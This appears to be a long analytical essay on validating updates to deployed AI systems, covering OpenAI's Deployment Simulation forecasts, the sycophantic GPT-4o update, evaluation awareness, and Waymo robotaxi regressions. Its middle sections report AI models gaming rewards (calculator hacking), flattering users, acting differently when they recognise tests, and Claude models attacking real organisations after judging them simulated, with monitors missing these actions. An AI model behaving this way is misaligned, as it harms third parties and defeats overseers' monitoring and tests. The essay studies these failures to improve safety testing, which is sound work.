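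A shield is a related protection that blocks individual actions that are too risky. Galesloot and colleagues calculate one from logged data. Their algorithm estimates the probability of each result of an action, puts an interval around each estimate, and uses the worst values within those intervals. It then removes actions that leave too low a chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. On four test problems, adding a shield to baseline bootstrapping usually prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data.

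The width of each interval depends on how many examples *N* there are:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*)

With δ at 0.001, 100 examples give a margin of about 0.19, and a margin of 0.001 requires 3.8 million examples. Galesloot and colleagues chose this formula for its simplicity and note that others may give tighter intervals. A more basic limitation is that the developer must specify in advance which states are unsafe and which results are possible. Any result left out is assigned a probability of exactly zero, so caution about the listed results can't protect against it.

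A system can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs and then slow down, stop or decline to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* adds a veto to a model that answers questions about images, so the model either gives its usual answer or abstains. The researchers set the veto's threshold by checking how many correct answers it would remove.

False alarms are one difficulty. Suppose one trip in a million contains a dangerous unfamiliar situation, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags one ordinary trip in a thousand. It will produce about a thousand false alarms for every real one, and the people receiving them may stop paying attention. The detector can also miss a dangerous input that looks familiar, as slow seepage does after a wet month.

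Training in simulation can make this worse. Before the update, the detector might react to a flooded road because the model hasn't been trained on one. The developer then trains the model and the detector on thousands of simulated floods, in which cars can safely drive through water that would stall a real car. Floods are now familiar to the detector, so it no longer reacts to them, and the model drives into the water.

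Finally, a system can request help from a person. People are good at understanding situations that no developer anticipated, but they need time and accurate information. A remote assistant can't help much when a crash is half a second away. Assistants can also give wrong answers, as one did to a robotaxi in Austin. After an update, they may have outdated ideas about when the system needs help, like the radiologist who knew only the old version's errors.

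The number of assistants matters too. If 3,000 cars each need two minutes of help every 100 minutes, about 60 people will be busy at any time. If a power failure turns off the traffic lights and each car needs that help every five minutes, the company needs about 1,200 people. Help is therefore most likely to run out during rare events that affect a whole city.

The dam's owner could pay an inspector to walk the embankment every week and look for new wet patches or muddy water. The inspections would provide evidence about slow erosion that doesn't depend on the simulator or the classifier. The inspector could miss the signs, or the owner could cancel the inspections to save money after several years in which neither the inspector nor the alarm detected anything.

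## Language models and simulated deployment

Developers of chat assistants get far more field feedback than the dam company. Each frozen version of a language model answers huge numbers of people, and many of them react within seconds. Developers still need simulation because the behaviors that worry them most are rare, and they want to find them before release. Simulation is also harder with language models because they can often recognize a test and may behave differently in one.

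### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

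Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the frank answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.66. If users' ratings have more than half the weight, training favors the flattering answer.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

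The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage, and on Monday it began reinstalling the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial was a staged release of the kind described in the previous section, and it failed because the fault raised the score the trial was measuring. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely but been just as misleading. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is probably better, though someone who comes to depend on flattery may stay satisfied for a long time.

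### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate how a new version will behave in ordinary use before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the method Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, after removing information that identifies the users. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
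2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. For each known kind of misbehavior, another language model grades the replies. If it flags *K* replies out of *N*, the forecast rate is (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). The small correction avoids a forecast of exactly zero for something that didn't turn up.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

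This is log replay applied to conversations. It needs no invented users, and its mix of requests is close to what the new model will receive.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of simulated deployment in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

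The audit's main success was finding calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found the behavior before GPT-5.1's release. The result is encouraging, but it is a single result on a fairly common fault, and they ran the audit after the release, when OpenAI already knew about the behavior.

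### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Individual forecasts ranged from excellent to badly wrong, as these examples from GPT-5.4 show.

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | Previous version | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
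| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and it pointed to a fall when the rate actually tripled.

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with an older OpenAI test, which uses prompts that made previous models misbehave. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). But three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had recorded a rate of zero for every version and therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older test in 7 of 10.

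A simpler method is to assume that every rate will stay the same as in the previous version. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation did not predict rates better than this method overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know which categories those are until after release.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. Those forecasts did better than the older test, but the lead was small enough that chance would produce one like it about 13% of the time. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. They corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the results, and they don't regard their final comparison as a confirmed finding. A high forecast is a good reason to investigate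 a behavior before release, but a low one isn't enough to rule it out.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The users and the model were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and has since fixed this.

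The comparison after release can miss a subtle kind of deception, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate and may overlook it both times. Many of the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A future model may write down less of its reasoning or learn to disguise it.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but in 64% of cases the replay still correctly predicted which of two models would do better.

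### What the old conversations leave out

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. The chance that a replay of 100,000 conversations contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

which is the same as the chance of discovering the once-in-50-years fault in five years. A 95% chance would take about three million conversations. OpenAI itself doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Yet an assistant that handled 100 million conversations a day would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

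The developer could replay each conversation ten times, which would help if the behavior depends on chance, but not if it depends on a situation missing from all the conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favors risky conversations, though they note that old conversations may not reveal dangers that come with new abilities.

As in any log replay, past users also can't react to the new model, so the simulation stops after one reply. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, so the one-reply limit may not matter much for faults that show up in a single answer. It seems more likely to matter for emotional reliance, which usually develops over many conversations. The forecast for GPT-5.4 missed a large rise in emotional reliance, although the simulation's other errors might explain the miss. OpenAI also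 connected emotional reliance with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a replay might not have caught that update's problems.

### Simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chat assistant because it acts on things outside the conversation. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or fetch web pages. The files have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test was meant to predict.

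*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. The bank replaces any tool that changes something with a stand-in that returns made-up answers in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The simulations leave out delays and whatever the real tools would have done to customers' accounts. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure show only that failures probably occur in less than 3% of cases. The tests are useful for catching common faults quickly, but Nubank still bases its release decisions on trials with real customers.

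OpenAI used a language model to imitate an agent's tools. Its researchers took about 120,000 tasks that the company's employees had given to a programming agent running on GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. When GPT-5.5 called a tool, a copy of GPT-5.4 made up the response. This copy had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

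The researchers then showed another instance of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar measure called the realism win rate for its simulated tests.

This is an impressive improvement, but GPT-5.4 was judging another GPT-5.4's work, and a more capable model might notice details that both miss. The original conversation also helps least when the new agent does something its predecessor never tried, which is when a developer most needs a realistic response.

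### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If recognition changes how the model behaves, a test stops measuring what the developer wants to know. Let *a* be the share of test cases that the model recognizes, *q*₁ its rate of misbehavior in those cases, and *q*₀ its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = *a* *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) *q*₀

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test cases, the misbehavior rate measured in testing is 0.01%. If it misclassifies 5.4% of real conversations as tests, the misbehavior rate in deployment is about 0.95%, nearly a hundred times the measured rate.

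Williams and colleagues measured three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2.

| Sign | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how others will oversee or judge it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

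The first figure was 5.1% for simulated deployments, and all three figures were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file named "solution". Its mistakes about real conversations largely involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first row measures whether GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked. The other two rows suggest that the model often doesn't consider whether it is being tested while it works, or at least doesn't write that it has. Still, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of tests that judge a model's alignment by its behavior. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception,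 and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

Developers can exclude test runs in which a model mentions being tested. Anthropic did this when choosing its main case studies from one set of simulated tests, but considers it far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Deployment Simulation goes further, because most of its conversations came from ordinary use. The close match in the averages is good evidence that ordinary replays don't look like tests, but weaker evidence about the rare conversations that matter most. Agents seldom stumble on a password or get asked to help with a weapon in real use, though testers create such situations constantly. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter asked whether the situations that make a model mention tests are also the ones that matter for safety. Someone replied with the example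 of tools that fail unexpectedly, which seem to prompt such remarks in both real and simulated use.

A model can therefore also mistake real deployment for a test. This can be harmful because some models behave worse when their reasoning describes the situation as fake.

### Training agents in simulated environments

Developers both train and test agents in simulation. A training environment might consist of a simulated computer, a task and a program that scores the result. An agent that has practiced on thousands of fake websites might learn that nothing it does to a website matters, and then act that way on a real one.

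Anthropic has published some evidence on this after several Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. One, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Two newer models did severe harm in about a third of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

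Mythos 5's mistaken claim that the systems were simulated may have been partly an excuse for finishing the task. When the researchers edited the evidence from the original incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed its decisions, it took some action against the company in about 69% of cases. Further proof that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

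Anthropic also searched its training records but found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior as acceptable. Most of these episodes came from tasks with a flaw that made the intended solution impossible. Milder biased reasoning was more common, but it fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, so training didn't seem to be rewarding it.

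There is better evidence that badly designed environments do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In a simulated test, this model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's released models ever did. Habits from training can also appear where they make no sense. An earlier model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, because some of its training tasks had included one. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and other faults.

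Environments that allow cheating are apparently not unusual. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The company suspects such flaws contributed to the incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause.

Developers have good reason to think that flawed simulations can make an agent more reckless, but much less reason to think that simulation itself does. The experiments can't settle this because they also took place in simulations, so a model that concluded its surroundings were fake was right.

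The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A grader that reads a model's reasoning may therefore miss some faults that it would catch if it saw only the model's actions.

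Since the incidents, Anthropic has added its first test using a cybersecurity exercise that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution. It also asks outside testers to replace statements such as "You do not have internet access" with instructions such as "You should not access the internet". The instruction would still have applied after somebody left a connection open and made the statement false.

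## Robotaxi software updates and what happened on the road, 2025–2026

Waymo is in a far better position to update its robotaxis than the dam company is to update its alarm. Besides its simulator, it has data from real driving. Its cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it can look up what any car did and install a fix on every car within a couple of weeks. Failures also come to light without the company's help, through school bus cameras and passengers' phones.

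Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes and entered floodwater. Two of these problems came back after a repair, even though updating a frozen system should work at least as well for robotaxis as for anything else. Waymo doesn't attribute any of the three faults to its simulator in its recall reports, so the cases are better evidence about noticing a fault and checking a repair than about the reality gap.

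### What outsiders can see of a release

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The agency does not approve a new software version before a company installs it, so Waymo doesn't need the kind of advance agreement that the FDA generally requires of medical manufacturers.

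Waymo's recall reports don't show how any particular version scored on the company's twelve acceptance criteria, though the version that caused the school-bus problem presumably met them. In the school-bus report, the company describes its testing of the repair only as "successful validation", without saying how many simulated buses the testing involved or whether it involved any real ones.

A robotaxi recall is often only a legal notice, because federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already repaired every car. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a May 2025 recall of software that sometimes failed to detect chains and gates and had caused at least seven low-speed crashes. Waymo had finished installing the repair in December 2024. The number of vehicles recalled is also a poor measure of how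 serious a fault is, because every car with the same software has the same fault.

### The school-bus regression

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17.

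In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to its August 20 release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had features to stop a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

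The old feature, keeping out of a bus's way, is sensible, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, so an engineer who tested each separately could have approved both. The regression appeared only when the two were combined and the car encountered a stopped bus.

Releasing the August version gradually didn't reveal the problem with school buses in time. The version reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and Waymo's first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. This may have been the Atlanta incident, although NHTSA says that car stopped first. Either the cars that got the update early met too few school buses, or nobody noticed what they did.

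In October, Waymo's engineers found out why more of its cars were passing school buses. On October 30 the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. Reinstalling the previous version would also have removed the fault, but Waymo fixed the new version instead, which kept any improvements in that release.

Waymo finished installing the repair eight weeks after the first known case. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, though only some of its cars still had the fault in the last two weeks. Waymo reported no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair.

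Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., as KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) describes. Waymo declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers".

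### Why the counts differ

Reports in late 2025 gave different totals for the same problem, mostly because they counted up to different dates. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cited 19 cases in Austin. Less than two weeks later, the school district knew of 20, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

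| Who counted | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the August release, September 25 to November 14 | 12 |
| Austin schools | Passes from the start of the school year to November 24 at the latest | 19 |
| Austin schools | Passes from the start of the school year to December 5 | 20 |
| Atlanta schools | Passes from May to December 5 | 6 |

Waymo counted only the citations it could link to one fault, while the districts counted every pass they knew of, whatever the cause. Atlanta's count begins in May, months before the August release, so some of its cases may have had a different cause. The Austin district told CBS News that its twentieth citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the software.

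These totals leave out the times a Waymo car waited properly for a stopped bus, so they can't be used to calculate how often the cars pass one. Twenty passes would be a very bad record over 200 encounters, but over 200,000 it would probably be better than most human drivers manage.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses in January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one of these incidents from video. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

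At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

A fourth car passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

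The software stopped the car and kept it there until a person gave a wrong answer. It didn't repeat the mistake that Waymo had fixed in November, so that fix could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this pass. Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route, bringing the district's total to at least 22. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause of either incident.

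The design of the question is partly to blame. A wrong "No" from the assistant can send the car towards a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer than necessary. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but both would see the same pictures and could make the same mistake.

NHTSA had already identified remote assistance as a possible problem. Almost six weeks before the January incident, it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain what role its remote assistants play around stopped school buses and how the company changes the screens they use.

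On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into whether Waymo's repair had been adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. If the earlier incidents include the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report, at least 13 incidents happened afterwards.

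Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In the autumn of 2025 it had received 12 related citations in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. About twenty school weeks passed between the end of March and the announcement of the inquiry. By the rule of three, twenty weeks without a citation put the rate below 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, less than a tenth of the autumn rate.

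The estimate assumes that districts and police kept issuing citations as readily as before. It also can't show which change ended the citations. Passes continued for months after the November repair, so the cause may have been a later update, better instructions for the assistants, or both.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It has since had to stop them twice. The table combines dates from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with dates from a later recall, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

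| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes or work zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars deal with planned closures |
| May 18 | 7, in the Bay Area | Waymo limited freeway driving again the next day, then updated the software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Freeway driving continued |
| November 9 | 3 | California banned driverless freeway operation on November 11, and Waymo stopped it nationwide |

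In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognize the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that enters a zone. It started installing the update on June 16 and began returning cars to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car had the new software. (Some news reports date the return to July.)

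On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits, called the company's driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard". The department noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action over the May incidents before the new ones occurred.

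Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reports that each appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. At the end of November, the company was still working on a repair for the problem with closed freeway lanes, and its only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways.

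The other recall concerns police directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source than the filings, reports that a robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal on May 8. When passing traffic briefly hid the officer, the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed this repair on November 6, six months after the crash.

The freeway counts don't suggest that the June update solved the problem. There were at least 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. But the two counts may use different definitions, and Waymo added freeway service in Miami and Austin between the two periods. If its cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn period, the rate per mile fell by more than two-thirds. Without the mileage, outsiders can't tell how much effect the update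 had.

The entries also came in clusters. Twelve of the 13 in spring happened on two days, five on one and seven on the other, because many cars with the same software met the same kind of closure. If one Waymo car misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to repeat the mistake, whereas a second human driver would probably read the cones correctly. Statistically, the spring entries are therefore closer to three independent events than to 13, which makes any comparison with the autumn even less certain.

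Waymo reacted more slowly in November than in May. In May, it limited freeway driving the day after its cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. In November, its cars were still driving on freeways and entering closed lanes four days after the incident near Burlingame.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car without stopping it. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The error was in the response to the water, so better detection alone would not have helped.

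Waymo restricted its cars' operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them from driving where and when faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists these restrictions as the interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles while Waymo developed a final one.

It was sensible to restrict service first and update the software later. A restriction takes hours, whereas a new version needs weeks of training and testing, and a hurried one might have introduced another regression. But restrictions have limits. In May, Waymo had to pause service altogether in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. A company can restrict service ahead of forecast rain, but a power outage in San Francisco that caused some of Waymo's robotaxis to shut down came without warning.

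### Safer on average

Waymo claims that its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers. It compares the number of crashes per mile that its cars have without a human driver with an estimate for people driving in the same cities. The figures have changed as the mileage has grown:

- In December 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).
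- By November 2026, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo's 170 million autonomous miles are too few to establish whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but plenty to compare rates of more common crashes. NPR reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

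The comparison depends on the estimated human crash rate. People have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so as Waymo drives more freeway miles, the human estimate has to include a matching share of them. An error in that share could shift the result by several percentage points, but only an enormous error could eliminate a difference of 80% or 90%.

A robotaxi fleet's total crashes can rise as it grows, even if its cars are getting safer. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

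Waymo's safety record is good evidence that its fleet is safer than human drivers on average, but almost no evidence about its faults around school buses and closed lanes, because Waymo reported no collisions from those faults. A car could pass a hundred stopped school buses without hitting anyone and have a perfect crash record, yet still hit a child who steps out at the next one.

Even a fault that causes crashes can have little effect on the average crash rate. If the August release had doubled the rate of serious crashes for eight weeks, the higher rate would have applied to about 16 million of the fleet's perhaps 140 million total miles. The reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 91% to 90%, and few readers of the company's safety page would have noticed.

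Some crashes are also hard to judge individually. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened another investigation. The crash counts against Waymo whether or not a careful human driver would have avoided it, which is fair because the estimate for human drivers also includes unavoidable crashes.

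### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, welcomed California's order. He told the New York Times that the freeway incidents were concerning and called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", as quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also said the restriction hurts Waymo because it needs freeways to serve airports, which he considers a huge part of the value of its business.

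Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who was more sympathetic, told a television station that the data still show automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often can't understand context.

Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. It told Engadget that the November recalls were standard steps in validating and refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The company also stresses that nobody was hurt.

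I find Koopman's argument more convincing. Waymo's crash record supports letting its cars keep driving on city streets, as California has, but not letting them stay on freeways while they keep entering closed lanes, especially since construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at speed. The incidents are also hard to describe as isolated, since they recurred after a recall and three cars made the same mistake in one place.

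### How anyone could tell that a repair worked

Whether Waymo repaired a fault depends on how broadly the fault is defined. The November update may have completely removed the narrow school-bus fault, an error in deciding when a car was blocking a priority vehicle. But Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses, which is the fault that matters to a parent. The freeway case is similar. Waymo addressed ramp closures in April and cones in June, then attributed the autumn entries to unusual circumstances.

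A developer can always define a fault so narrowly that the repair succeeds. Regulators could prevent this by describing the required behavior before the developer starts work. For example, they could require that a car never pass a stopped school bus, even on bad advice from an assistant.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that count for each software version, the agency could compare how often the cars passed stopped buses before and after the repair. It could also check Peña's claim about human drivers if it had a similar count for them. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, so on some streets a robotaxi could often pass stopped buses and still do better than human drivers.

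Cameras on school buses record Waymo's cars passing them whether or not the company notices, which is probably one reason this fault attracted so much attention. Coned-off areas have no such cameras, so unless a worker, a passenger or the police report that a car has entered one, the public depends on Waymo's own monitoring to learn of it.

The DMV will lift its order once Waymo has shown that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Construction is common enough for Waymo to collect evidence on real roads fairly quickly. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand of the closed lanes they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters in which the car stayed out of the lane. Test cars with specialists behind the wheel to take over would reach that number in two months if they met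 50 closures a night.

The closures would also have to vary. Driving past the same row of cones 3,000 times would show very little about how a robotaxi handles a lane that closed an hour ago, with half the cones knocked over and a police car parked across the shoulder.
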